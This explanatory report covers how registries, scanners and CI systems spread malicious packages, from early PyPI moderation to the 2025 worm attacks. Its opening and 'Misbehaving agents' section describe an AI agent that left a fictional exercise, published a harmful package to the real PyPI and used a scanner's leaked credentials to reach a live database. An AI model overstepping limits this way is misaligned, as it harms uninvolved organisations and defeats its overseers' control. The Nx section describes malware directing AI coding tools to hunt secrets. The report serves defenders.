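# How package registries, malware scanners and build systems can spread harmful code made by AI agents

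## How an uploaded package comes to run without anyone choosing it

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an AI agent uploaded a harmful package to the public Python package registry under a name almost nobody used, and that fifteen separate systems installed and ran it. The agent did not know those systems existed, and they fetched the package as a matter of routine.

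Most programs today consist largely of code that their authors did not write. A programmer who needs a date parser, or a client for some web service, takes one from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI (for Python), npm (for JavaScript) or RubyGems (for Ruby). A package is a bundle of files with a name, a version number and a list of its dependencies, the other packages it needs. A program called a package manager fetches the package, then automatically fetches its dependencies, and theirs in turn. One command can bring in hundreds of packages that the programmer has never heard of.

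Anyone can upload a package to PyPI. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious packages, puts the number of packages there at nearly 640,000. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files, or roughly 350 projects and over 10,000 files a day. No staff could read all of that before release, so packages go public first and are checked afterwards.

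### The path of one package

The publisher first opens an account. PyPI asks for an email address, rejects some throwaway mail services and puts a bot check on the registration page. These checks slow people down more than they stop them. The agent in the July case spent most of its session getting to the point where it could upload, but it succeeded. Established projects can use Trusted Publishing, which lets them publish from a named build workflow with a short-lived credential instead of a stored password, but newcomers don't need it. The publisher then picks an unclaimed name and uploads the files.

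Within moments, the package appears in a public list of changes. PyPI's *RSS Feeds* page describes one feed of newly created projects and another of new releases, in which each entry has a name, a description and a link. Any program can poll these feeds, which is how programs find a package that has no users.

Some downloads of a new package come from mirrors, which are copies of the registry that universities, companies or cloud providers keep for speed or safety. Bandersnatch, a common mirroring program for PyPI, reads the registry's metadata to find files the mirror lacks, then downloads them. Automated package scanners download new packages at about the same time to check them for malware.

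*Download pumping*, a study by the security firm Tenable, measured how many automated downloads a package attracts on npm. Tenable published test packages that did nothing and that no human had reason to want. Each new version drew about 136 downloads when only the version number changed, about 142 when the package contained an install script, and about 158 when that script changed with every version. Tenable interprets the increase as a sign that install scripts prompt more scanning. The increase is weak evidence because there were only three test packages, but the finding that each version gets at least a hundred or so automated downloads looks solid.

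Some of the machines that download a package also install it, and some of those run its code. If someone recognises the package as harmful, the registry can delete it or quarantine it, which blocks further installation pending review. In the July case, the package was removed about an hour after it was uploaded. Mirrors can still hold copies of a package after the registry removes it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found over 4,500 malicious packages on the main PyPI mirrors. Four of the mirrors each held more than a thousand, while two others held only a few, so the number seems to depend a good deal on how a mirror handles deletions.

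### Where the code can run

Installation is the earliest point at which a package's code can run, and attackers favour it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) compared seven programming ecosystems and found that all except Go and Java's Maven let a package run code while it is being installed. This code has legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine, but it runs with the permissions of the user installing it. GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* warns that those permissions extend to files, login keys and cloud credentials.

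Pip, the standard Python installer, runs the build script in a source package but only unpacks a pre-built package, which has no such script. Pip prefers pre-built packages, but an uploader can get around this by offering only source. The npm installer used to run install scripts automatically. Since version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, it ignores dependencies' install scripts unless the project has explicitly allowed them.

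That change does not affect code that runs on import, when a program loads the package to use it. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) explains that the Python interpreter then executes every statement at the top level of the loaded file. A harmful package can also hide its code in a function that users are likely to call.

A Python package can also install a small configuration file, with a name ending in .pth, that the interpreter reads whenever it starts. If a line in that file begins with the word "import", the interpreter executes the whole line. Starting Python for any purpose therefore runs that code, even if no program on the machine mentions the package. Warsaw (2026) noted in *PEP 829*, a proposal to change this, that recent attacks had used it. Python 3.15, released in October 2026, adds a new type of startup file that names a specific function to call, and deprecates the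 old import lines. For now, those lines still run when no matching new-style file is present. Warsaw acknowledged that a malicious package can use the new mechanism too, but it does let an auditor see where startup code is.

Building a package's documentation can run the package's code. Some documentation tools only parse text, but others import the package to read the descriptions embedded in its code, or compile it first, and either step runs whatever the package's author put there. This is easy to overlook because building documentation sounds like text processing.

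*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that 15,583 of 16,223 malicious packages with a labelled trigger (96%) run their harmful code at installation. That share is probably too high, because the packages come from a collection that records what isolated sandbox runs revealed, and those runs are more likely to miss a package that waits for a real program to call it.

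None of this happens when a machine only copies a file, so download counts are a poor guide to harm. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, the registry counts the package files it serves, including those it serves to build servers, mirrors and analysis robots. Tenable's researchers pushed one test package to 17,000 downloads in about an hour from an office laptop. The 219 malicious PyPI packages reported in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* had 39,420 downloads in three months. That is an average of 180 each, not far above what a single version of an empty package drew in Tenable's npm test.

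Download counts can also be too low. Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists caches and private mirrors among the reasons for calling PyPI's counts "highly inaccurate". A company may download a file once and install it on a thousand machines. A harmful package's reach, meaning the number of separate systems on which it runs, therefore has to be counted separately from its downloads.

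### What fetches a new package

The automated systems that consume packages differ in what they do with them and in what a hostile package could use when it runs. The two most important differences are whether the machine holds credentials, such as passwords, access tokens or keys, and whether it has open egress, meaning that code on it can send traffic to the internet at large. The table describes typical set-ups, and individual ones vary.

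| Consumer | Usually runs package code? | Tends to hold credentials? | Open egress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | No, it copies files | Few | Matters little, since nothing runs |
| Package scanner | Only if it uses dynamic analysis | It should not, but some do | Often, so that malware shows its behaviour |
| Documentation builder | Often, by compiling or importing | Sometimes, for publishing the pages | Varies |
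| Dependency-update bot | Sometimes, to work out versions | Yes, for the repositories it updates | Often |
| CI job | Yes, it installs, builds and tests | Often, for publishing and deployment | Usually |
| Coding agent | Yes, when it installs or tests | Often the developer's own | Usually, unless someone has restricted it |

In continuous integration (CI), servers automatically build and test software whenever its code changes, and often publish the result. Each CI job typically begins on a clean machine and installs the project's dependencies from scratch. If the project asks for "any version 1.x" instead of one exact version, the job may install a release that is minutes old. Some installers can refuse versions younger than a chosen age, a setting known as a dependency cooldown. A job that publishes or deploys software needs credentials, and code from a dependency may run in the same environment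 as those credentials.

Dependency-update bots feed new releases into continuous integration (CI). GitHub's Dependabot, for example, watches for new versions of a project's dependencies and proposes upgrades. GitHub tells security researchers on its *Dependabot* page that update jobs "are designed to execute arbitrary code". The jobs run this code inside a sandbox, a machine or process isolated so that code inside it cannot affect anything else. GitHub does not count access to the public internet from inside the sandbox as an escape.

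An attack in March 2026 showed how fast these bots act. An attacker published malicious versions of axios, a very popular JavaScript package, and Dependabot made the first upgrade in a public repository five minutes later, according to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. At least 895 public repositories moved to a malicious version. Each upgrade only edited a list of dependencies, and the harmful code ran wherever a CI job or a developer then installed from that list, so the count of repositories doesn't measure how widely the code ran.

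Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a developer, choose dependencies themselves. They sometimes name packages that do not exist, and attackers have begun to register the names that models tend to invent. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) demonstrates a more deliberate method, in which a malicious skill (an add-on that extends what an agent can do) steers the agent toward a dependency the attacker has chosen.

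Mirrors and scanners process any new package, as do the documentation services that build pages for everything on a registry. CI jobs and update bots fetch a package only if some project already depends on its name, and a coding agent fetches it only if it has a reason to. A package that nobody needs will therefore be fetched mostly by mirrors and scanners. Ladisa and colleagues write that an attacker must make the package available, get somebody to install it, and get its code to run. Getting an obscure package installed used to be the hard part, but a scanner that installs everything will install it and run its code.

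### Why defenders run suspect code

Running an unknown package to find out whether it is dangerous seems strange when there is a reasonable alternative, static analysis, which examines the package's files without running them. It searches for known malicious patterns, odd metadata, or code that reads credentials and opens a network connection. It takes little computing power and cannot trigger harmful code in the package.

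Static scanning also misses a lot of harmful code. *FuseChain* (2026) notes that it often fails on code that is obfuscated, that arrives from elsewhere after installation, or that is triggered only by some condition at run time. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes a campaign the security firm tracked in 2026, in which packages download and run a second program once they are installed. Someone who reads such a package's files sees the downloader but not the program it fetches. Registry operators have also named false alarms as a major barrier to automatic scanning, and a suspicious-looking line of code is weaker evidence than a record of the package stealing something.

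Dynamic analysis means installing or running a package on a test machine and recording what it does. Package Analysis, an open-source project with the usual setup, monitors registries for new packages and queues each one. A worker process then runs the package in a sandbox and records the files it touches, the addresses it contacts and the commands it executes. The results go into a public database. The project also compares versions over time to catch packages that were harmless until an update.

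If a scanner's sandbox had no outbound network access, it would record a package's attempt to download a second program but nothing after that. The scanner's operator therefore has a reason to leave the connection open, but stolen data can leave through it too.

### How defensive automation enlarges harm

If the sandbox is empty, running the package does little damage. The code reaches one more system, and its author may learn that it has run somewhere.

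The harm can be greater when the machine that runs the package holds credentials. In the July case, one of the fifteen systems, a security company's scanner, exposed its credentials to the agent's code, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in a note to clients that the scanner had "operated as designed" and had become part of the path of compromise. The scanner was doing its job when it installed the package, but a package under test should not have been able to reach those credentials.

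Human attackers have built campaigns on this. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described malware in an npm package that steals credentials from cloud accounts, CI systems and developers' machines, then inserts itself into every npm package the victim can publish. The second-stage reach consists of the further systems and packages compromised this way, and it is not limited to the original package's users.

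Defensive tools can also carry harmful code. Many projects trust a security scanner enough to run it inside their CI jobs, alongside the credentials those jobs hold. An attacker who gains control of the scanner's releases gets code into all of those jobs at once. This happened to a widely used scanner in March 2026. Better sandboxing of suspect packages would not have helped, because projects don't sandbox tools they trust.

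### Misbehaving agents and human attackers

An agent may publish a harmful package because it oversteps while doing a legitimate task, or because a person is using it to attack. In the July case, Anthropic had given the model a hacking exercise with fictional targets, and the model overstepped. In its fuller assessment that September, Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide anything.

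The model's overstepping was more than an innocent mistake, though. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing to the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, then convinced itself that the registry was simulated. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it was calling the model's conduct misaligned and reckless.

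Nearly all the evidence on how malicious packages spread comes from human attackers, but the evidence about distribution also applies to agents. Feeds, mirrors, scanners and bots respond to a new version regardless of who published it. Tenable's test packages drew a hundred or so downloads even though they were empty.

AI agents may differ from human attackers in motive, choice of package name and volume. Human attackers mostly want credentials they can use or sell, so they target widely used packages. The axios attackers hijacked a maintainer's account to poison a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, according to the security company Trend Micro. They also uploaded a supporting package about 18 hours ahead so that it would not look brand new, and their malware erased its own traces. The agent in the July case took its package's name from a setup guide inside the exercise, because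 it expected the fictional company's machines to install a package of that name. It had no reason to want a popular name, though an agent with a different task might.

Volume is the least reliable difference between the npm campaign and the incident with Anthropic's agent. Sonatype counted 846 components in the campaign, whose operator had apparently automated the creation of accounts and packages. Anthropic's agent published three versions of one package, but it did so in a single run, and Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs. An AI developer repeats its tests at a scale few criminals would attempt, so even if agents rarely overstep in this way, they could put more than one package on a registry.

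## Before 2025: registries and security firms automate malware scanning

As late as August 2019, PyPI, npm and RubyGems published new packages without any automatic analysis or manual review for malware (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*). All three relied on outsiders to notice and report suspicious packages.

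People reported malware to PyPI by emailing an address that reached four administrators, most of them volunteers. One of them would read the suspect files, look at the uploader's history, delete the project and reply. According to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), the administrators removed 38 projects in 2017 and 65 in 2019, few enough for four people to handle by email. They removed about 500 in 2020, about 27,000 in 2021 and over 12,000 in 2022. Someone had to deal with each project, but these totals are a poor measure of danger because they include spam and most of the 2021 peak came from dependency confusion, a technique described below.

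By 2023, PyPI's administrators were struggling to keep up with emailed reports. PyPI counted 1,303 email threads between March and mid-August, about eight a day. Most got an answer within about eight hours and nearly all within a few days, but reports that came in overnight waited until an administrator woke up. Different researchers sometimes reported the same package, and someone had to handle each message. One weekend that May, too few administrators were available to deal with the attacks, and PyPI suspended new registrations for about 30 hours. Veracode's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks* reports that the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind PyPI, attributed the suspension simply to staffing. That explanation is probably correct, and staffing also limited how quickly PyPI could handle reports.

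### What the first measurements found

Meanwhile, two research groups tried to find out how much malware the registries held and how long it stayed there. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Ohm, Plate and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages from advisories and security blogs. The registries had already deleted most of the code, but the team recovered 174 of the packages from old mirrors, internet archives and research collections, and read them by hand. Those 174 had been published between November 2015 and November 2019.

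On average, 209 days passed between a malicious package's upload and the first public report of it. The median was 67 days, but a minority of packages went unreported for much longer, up to 1,216 days, which raised the average. One PyPI package that fetched a script for stealing login keys went unnoticed for about a year and was discovered only after a second package listed it as a dependency.

These figures cover only packages that someone caught, which can make a registry look better than it is. Ohm and colleagues thought malicious packages tended to be detected sooner on RubyGems than on the other registries. Searching at about the same time, Duan and colleagues found 291 previously unreported malicious packages on RubyGems, 41 on npm and 7 on PyPI. If few people are looking for malicious packages on a registry, few will be caught, and the average detection time may be misleadingly short.

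Duan and colleagues scanned all three registries, over a million packages, without waiting for reports. They copied the packages and ran them through their own pipeline on 20 workstations. The pipeline first compared metadata, for instance to find names close to those of popular packages. Static analysis then traced whether a package could send the contents of files over the network, or download and execute something. For the dynamic analysis, the pipeline installed each package in a container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the host's operating system. It ran any ready-made programs in the package, imported it and called its functions, while a monitor recorded files, network addresses and processes. Simple rules flagged suspicious behaviour, such as reading the folder where login keys are kept, and people checked what the rules flagged.

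Duan and colleagues reported 339 packages, and the registries confirmed and removed 278 of them. Three of these had more than 100,000 downloads each, though the researchers warn that continuous integration inflates such counts. When they added 312 cases that others had already reported, a fifth of the combined set had stayed online for over 400 days and had more than a thousand downloads. Registries tended to remove popular packages sooner, possibly because more people could notice the malware.

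Running packages at scale had found malware that nobody had reported to the registries, but the method's weaknesses were clear from the start. Of the malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues collected, 41% checked some condition before doing anything harmful. A hijacked version of rest-client, a popular Ruby package, attacked only when it ran in a production system, so running it in a test container would not have triggered the attack. Ohm and colleagues also found that only 56% of the packages ran their harmful code at installation. That fits the suspicion that the later figure of 96%, which came from sandbox runs, is too high, though attackers may also have changed their habits in between.

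Scanners also flagged harmless packages, because some of these download things while they install and others report usage statistics to their developers. Duan and colleagues reported a package of the second kind to npm, whose staff were unsure what to do because they had no policy on when tracking users becomes stealing from them.

The danger to the scanner that Duan and colleagues discuss is damage to its host machine. They used containers to protect the host against threats such as a package written to delete files and use up memory. That is a sensible worry for a laboratory, and containers deal with it reasonably well.

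By November 2020, a single engineer could scan a whole registry this way. Jordan Wright, who worked at the payments company Stripe, installed all 268,000 packages on PyPI in containers and logged what each did during installation (Willison, 2020). According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Scan for Supply-Side Threats in Open Source*, hundreds of packages opened network connections, but only a few looked potentially malicious.

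### Why an unclaimed name is an opening

Most of the malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues collected relied on typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to mistype it. In 2020 the security researcher Alex Birsan found a method that didn't depend on typos. He was looking for weaknesses at PayPal when a colleague showed him some of the company's code found on GitHub. According to Threatpost, the code's list of dependencies mixed public npm packages with names that did not exist on npm, most likely packages that PayPal kept on its own servers. Birsan wondered what would happen if he published packages under those names.

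A company that writes packages for its own use usually keeps them in a private registry and takes everything else from a public one. Its installers may then search both. Willison (2021) points out that pip, when run with a particular option, checks both registries and installs whichever package has the highest version number. A stranger can therefore displace the company's package by uploading one to the public registry with the same name and a higher version number. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* traces the problem to referring to internal packages by name alone, without specifying who should supply them.

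Companies do not treat these names as secrets. They appear in setup guides, build scripts and forum posts, and Sophos' *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) notes that a name embedded in code sent to a web browser cannot stay secret. Companies also do not think to register the names publicly, since nobody outside the company would want them. An internal document that tells people to install a package can therefore use a name that anyone can register. If no private copy exists either, the install command fails until somebody registers the name, and then it succeeds. The setup guide in the July 2026 exercise contained such a name.

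Birsan tested the idea on companies that had agreed to it through bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders who find security flaws) or private arrangements. He scanned millions of the companies' web domains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Hacks Apple and Microsoft* reports that he extracted hundreds of JavaScript package names that nobody had claimed on npm. He uploaded packages under those names, then did the same with Python and Ruby names on PyPI and RubyGems. Each package contained a script that ran at installation and reported back to him through messages disguised as address lookups, which corporate networks seldom block.

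The packages ran inside more than 35 organisations, most of them with over a thousand employees. Shopify's build system installed one a few hours after Birsan uploaded it, according to The Hacker News (2021), and another ran on several machines inside Apple's network. These accounts omit the total number of organisations he tried, so it is hard to say how often the method worked, except for Ruby, where Birsan found internal names belonging to eight organisations and four of them were vulnerable.

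Birsan needed to know whose machine had run his package, so his script sent the user name, the machine's name and the folder it was running in. He also had the machine's external network address. A folder named after an internal project, on a machine with a company's address, identifies the company fairly well. A scanner's disposable test machine would more likely show a generic user name and a cloud provider's address. Birsan said he wanted to give security teams enough information to find the affected systems without mistaking his test for a real attack. The same details let him count organisations instead of downloads, which comes much closer to measuring reach, although his figure of "more than 35" organisations does not give the number of machines. The companies had consented to tests only on their own systems, but the script also ran on anyone else's machine that installed the packages.

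Birsan earned over $130,000 in rewards, and imitators followed quickly, hence the peak in PyPI's removals in 2021.

### Scanning by execution becomes a public service

In April 2022 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body to which Google belongs, launched Package Analysis, the project described earlier that installs new packages and publishes what they do. Unlike Wright's one-time scan of PyPI, the project was meant to be ongoing, and Google (2022) described it as running every package uploaded to the popular registries. It runs packages in gVisor, a sandbox that puts an extra layer between the package and the operating system, and records their network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system).

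The project found more than 200 malicious packages on PyPI and npm in a month. Brown and Wheeler (2022), in *Introducing Package Analysis*, say that the vast majority were dependency confusion or typosquatting packages, which typically ran a short script at installation and sent back a few details about the machine. They thought most of these came from researchers seeking bug bounties, because nobody had tried to disguise the scripts, which took little beyond a machine name or a user name. Duan and colleagues had similarly found that about three quarters of the information-stealing packages in their set collected only such less sensitive details.

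Brown and Wheeler still counted the packages as malicious, reasoning that any of them could have done far more harm to the people who installed them. That seems right for a scanner, which can record only what a package does. It is hard to tell from that record whether the person behind a package wanted to earn a reward, get a company's secrets or finish an exercise.

### When security tools pass material on

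Antivirus services had been processing strangers' files for much longer than package scanners had. Google's VirusTotal checks each uploaded file with about 70 antivirus products and automatically shares it with their makers and other security firms. In April 2022 the Israeli company Cysource announced that its researchers had run commands inside VirusTotal by uploading an image file that exploited a known flaw in ExifTool, a program that reads the descriptive data in images.

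iTnews' *Google's VirusTotal service vulnerable for over eight months* quotes Cysource as saying that every new variant of the file went on to more machines. The researchers said they had gained high-privilege access to more than 50 internal hosts, which they believed belonged to Google, its customers and its partners.

According to The Daily Swig, VirusTotal's founder, Bernardo Quintero, rejected the central claim. He said that none of the machines belonged to VirusTotal, that VirusTotal did not use the vulnerable version of ExifTool, and that he had told Cysource so a year earlier. The code had run on the systems of third parties that analyse samples from VirusTotal. The Hacker News (2022), which had published Cysource's findings first, revised its article to reflect this and added that Quintero regarded the behaviour as intended.

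Quintero has the better case on ownership. When Cysource answered on 10 May, it pointed to Google's bug bounty process and said that Google and VirusTotal had collaborated on the published article, but it did not say which of the machines were VirusTotal's. The figure of 50 is also less certain than it looks, because it is unclear from the account whether the file ran on every host or whether the researchers reached some hosts through others. Reports also differ on when the flaw was fixed. The Hacker News says the fix came immediately after Cysource's report of April 2021, while iTnews dates it to January 2022. If the machines belonged to many firms, each firm would have updated on its own schedule, which might explain the discrepancy.

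Neither side disputes that a single upload led to code running on machines of firms that had no dealings with the uploader. Cysource considered this a flaw in VirusTotal, while Quintero considered it the responsibility of the firms that had not updated their software. ExifTool's maintainers had released a corrected version on 13 April 2021, more than two weeks before Cysource reported the problem, which supports Quintero's view. The case is the closest precedent for the package incidents of 2026, although Cysource needed a flaw in the scanning software, and a package can run code without one if the scanner installs it.

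Later in 2022, the security firm Positive Security found that another automated service, Urlscan.io, was leaking its users' private links. Urlscan.io visits web addresses that people submit and reports what it finds, and many companies connect it to tools that check every link in incoming email. Some of these tools submitted the links as public scans, which anybody could search. The Daily Swig's *Urlscan.io API unwittingly leaks sensitive URLs, data* lists password reset links, requests to sign documents, meeting invitations and invoices among what the researchers found.

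If a company's email checker published every link it scanned, an attacker could request a password reset for an employee, wait for the link to appear on urlscan.io and take over the account. To trace the source, Positive Security wrote to many of the exposed email addresses. It got one reply, from an employer whose tool had published the link to an employee's work contract. The employer found a configuration error in its own automation.

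Urlscan.io made its privacy settings more prominent, added rules for deleting sensitive results and contacted customers who submitted large numbers of public scans. Its chief executive, Johannes Gilger, said such a service would always carry some risk of unintended disclosure. Sophos' *Public URL scanning tools* likewise says the site cannot reliably protect people who submit something they should have kept private. The extent of the leak stayed unclear for years. Ramadan, Abdou and colleagues (2026) attempted a large-scale measurement of such leaks across urlscan.io, VirusTotal and similar services in *The Silent Spill*.

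### PyPI opens a channel for outside scanners

PyPI was also trying to make better use of the people who already scanned its packages. In June 2023, Mohanan (2023) wrote in *Announcing the launch of PyPI Malware Reporting and Response project* that the existing process of reporting malware by email "cannot scale easily" and made automated takedown impossible. PyPI planned to replace it through a funded project that would let software submit reports, identify reliable reporters and eventually act when enough of them agreed.

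PyPI started with a shared inbox, so that two administrators would not answer the same message and no message would be missed. In the inbox's first weeks, PyPI answered 80% of reports within an hour, up from 68%, and all of them within twelve hours. This only weakly suggests an improvement, because the samples were small, with 31 conversations in the new system and 59 in the comparison.

PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) announced in March that project pages now had a "Report project as malware" button, visible to anyone logged in. Users give a reason and a link to the suspicious lines of code. Selected researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, could also send reports directly from their own software.

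In August, PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024) reported that administrators had resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours, and that nearly all of those had taken less than a minute of work. It also reported that the time malware stayed live had fallen from months and days to hours and minutes. The chart behind this second claim leaves out nights and weekends because PyPI had no round-the-clock team. One report over the Fourth of July weekend waited about 6,000 minutes, or just over four days. Malware uploaded on a Friday evening is therefore likely to stay live longer than the chart suggests.

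PyPI had received roughly 1,400 reports through the new system, from 76 distinct reporters. Three of them had each sent more than 200, so those three probably supplied over 40% of the total. If one had stopped scanning, PyPI would have received noticeably fewer reports.

Administrators still had only one real remedy, deletion, which is close to irreversible and makes a false alarm costly. In August 2024 they began to use quarantine as a milder alternative. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* explains that a quarantined project disappears from the index that installers consult and that its owner cannot change it, but an administrator can restore it intact. An administrator can apply the block from a phone on a Sunday if need be. In the first months, PyPI quarantined about 140 projects and released just one, whose owner had hidden the workings of the code against PyPI's rules and then put that right.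 (Since August 2025, as PyPI (2025) announced, installers and mirrors can also look up whether a project is in quarantine.)

An administrator still had to quarantine each project manually, and PyPI had one full-time security employee. At the end of 2024, PyPI was still discussing a plan to quarantine a project automatically once two Observers, or one Observer and one ordinary user, had reported it. It was working out how many reports to require and whose to treat as credible.

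Speed mattered in this arrangement because the sooner an outside firm fetched, ran and reported a new package, the fewer people would install it. PyPI's falling response times suggested that this was working. Each firm decided for itself how to run a package and what else the package could access while it ran. Few people had reason to question that by the end of 2024. The VirusTotal case put at risk firms that had not updated their software, and the links leaked at urlscan.io came largely from companies that had misconfigured their own tools.

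## From March 2025: attacks that spread through build systems

Like security firms, CI servers run strangers' code on machines that hold something worth stealing. They do this all day, and the code can often access the credentials for a project's next release. In 2025, attackers repeatedly used one project's build to break into another's.

### tj-actions: a moved label

Many open-source projects build their software on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, using ready-made steps, called actions, that other people write. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a proposed change affects. According to Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), more than 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025.

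Projects usually refer to an action by its tag, a version label that the action's owner can move to different code. Once somebody moves the tag, every project that refers to it runs the new code in its next build, without anyone accepting an upgrade. Projects can prevent this by pinning the action, which means naming one exact version of its code, but most had not done so.

The attacker reached changed-files through another action, reviewdog/action-setup. The reviewdog project automatically invited contributors to join and gave them write access, and its maintainer later agreed that this may have been how the attacker got in. On 11 March, someone pointed a reviewdog tag at malicious code for just under two hours. The build of changed-files depended on that action indirectly, through one other dependency, so it ran the code and leaked a token that let the attacker change the project.

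At first the attacker targeted only an open-source project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Coinbase's build ran malicious code at 15:10 UTC on 14 March and leaked a token with write access. A maintainer removed the vulnerable workflow at 16:37, and Coinbase told Unit 42 that the attack did no damage. Twenty minutes after the workflow was removed, the attacker pointed every changed-files tag to malicious code. Unit 42 could not explain why the attacker suddenly switched from a targeted attack to such a noisy one.

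The malicious code searched the build machine's memory for credentials and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the project is public. The security firm StepSecurity noticed the same day. According to BeyondMachines, GitHub took the action down at 14:00 UTC on 15 March, about 21 hours after the tags moved. Cohen and Troper's *15 Hours of Open-Sourced Hell* gives the duration as 15 hours. The US cybersecurity agency CISA was more cautious and told users, in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), to check every build from 12 March to noon on 15 March.

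Far fewer than 23,000 repositories leaked anything. GitGuardian found about 14,000 public repositories whose workflow files had mentioned the action in the previous six months. Only 1,104 of their workflows ran during the attack, and 276 of those showed signs of exploitation. The security firm Endor Labs counted repositories instead of workflows. According to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*, Endor Labs found that 5,416 repositories referred to the action and 614 ran it in the period. Of these, 218 leaked secrets, which is 4% of the repositories that referred to the action and about a third of those that ran it.

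GitGuardian's count is probably too low, because the owners of another 256 runs had already deleted their logs, as they were advised to do at the time. Even if all of those runs had leaked something, the total would be under half of the workflows that ran. Most projects avoided the attack because they didn't happen to build anything in those hours. Others had pinned the action, or had run it before the tags moved.

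The leaked credentials were also of limited use. GitGuardian found 603, of which 77% were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job. When it tested them, it could confirm only 1% of the total as still valid. Such tokens have usually expired by the time an attacker can collect them from build logs. GitGuardian took this as a hint that mass theft was not the aim.

Unit 42 also mapped the repositories that depended on reviewdog/action-setup, directly or through other actions, and counted 159,986 at the outermost level. The number known to have leaked secrets is several hundred times smaller. Dependency counts are likely to overstate an attack's reach in this way because they include every project that the code could have reached, while secrets leaked only from projects that ran a build during the attack, used an unpinned action and had a credential to steal.

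### Nx: a stolen publishing token

Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, has about six million installs a week. In August 2025 an attacker found that one of its GitHub workflows, which checked the titles of proposed changes, could be made to run commands. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the attack for the Nx team, describes how the attacker used this flaw to start the project's publishing workflow with an altered script. The script stole the token that Nx used to publish on npm, and the attacker then published malicious versions directly.

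The first went up at 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Strumpflohner says the packages were live for four hours, which is right for Nx itself. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, shows that two minor packages stayed up for almost twelve hours, until the next morning.

The malware ran when someone installed the package. It gathered login keys and access tokens, then posted them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for AI coding tools on the machine (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and instructed them to search for sensitive files.

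The AI search contributed little. GitGuardian (2025) found that the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems, but only 95 produced the list of files it wanted. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and that Gemini's default restriction to the project folder blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the tools searched only Nx's own folder. In Wiz's sample, the AI-assisted part of the theft yielded about 20,000 files but fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. The ordinary script found far more. These results reflect the AI tools of August 2025 and are a weak guide to what malware could get from later ones.

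Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets were published. In a second stage, which began on 28 August, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts and over 6,700 repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in them, about 11,000 of which still worked. The second stage exposed many more credentials than the first, from repositories that may never have used Nx.

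Removing the packages did not stop this, because the stolen tokens still worked. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to roughly 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. The main packages had an exposure time (from upload to quarantine or removal) of about four hours. Yet Wiz reports that a third attack began on the evening of 31 August, using two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

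Almost 100 of the leaked npm tokens also remained valid, and each could have let a stranger publish new versions of someone else's packages. In the Nx attack, a person would have had to do this by hand for each victim.

### Shai-Hulud: the same theft, automated

The Shai-Hulud malware, which GitHub learned of on 14 September 2025, automated that step. It was a worm, meaning it spread from victim to victim without further work by its author.

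The cycle begins when a developer or a CI job installs an infected package and its install-time code runs. The code searches the machine for credentials and sends what it finds to the attacker. If it finds a token for publishing on npm, it logs in as the victim, adds itself to the victim's other packages and publishes new versions of them. Other developers and CI jobs routinely install those versions, and some of their machines also hold publishing tokens. A CI job that both installs dependencies and publishes releases can complete the worm's whole cycle by itself.

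Counts of the packages affected by the September outbreak differ by a factor of almost three. On 23 September, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 500, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure counts package versions. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 versions, or about 2.6 versions per package, and GitGuardian found a similar ratio in the November outbreak. However, GitHub, which owns npm and should know the correct count, also wrote of removing more than 500 packages.

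GitHub also blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware, which stopped that version of the worm from spreading. A new version appeared on 24 November. According to Unit 42, it kept running in the background on developers' machines after the installation appeared to finish normally. The worm could also register an infected machine with GitHub as a build machine, which let the attacker keep sending it commands. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, which together had over 20 million weekly downloads.

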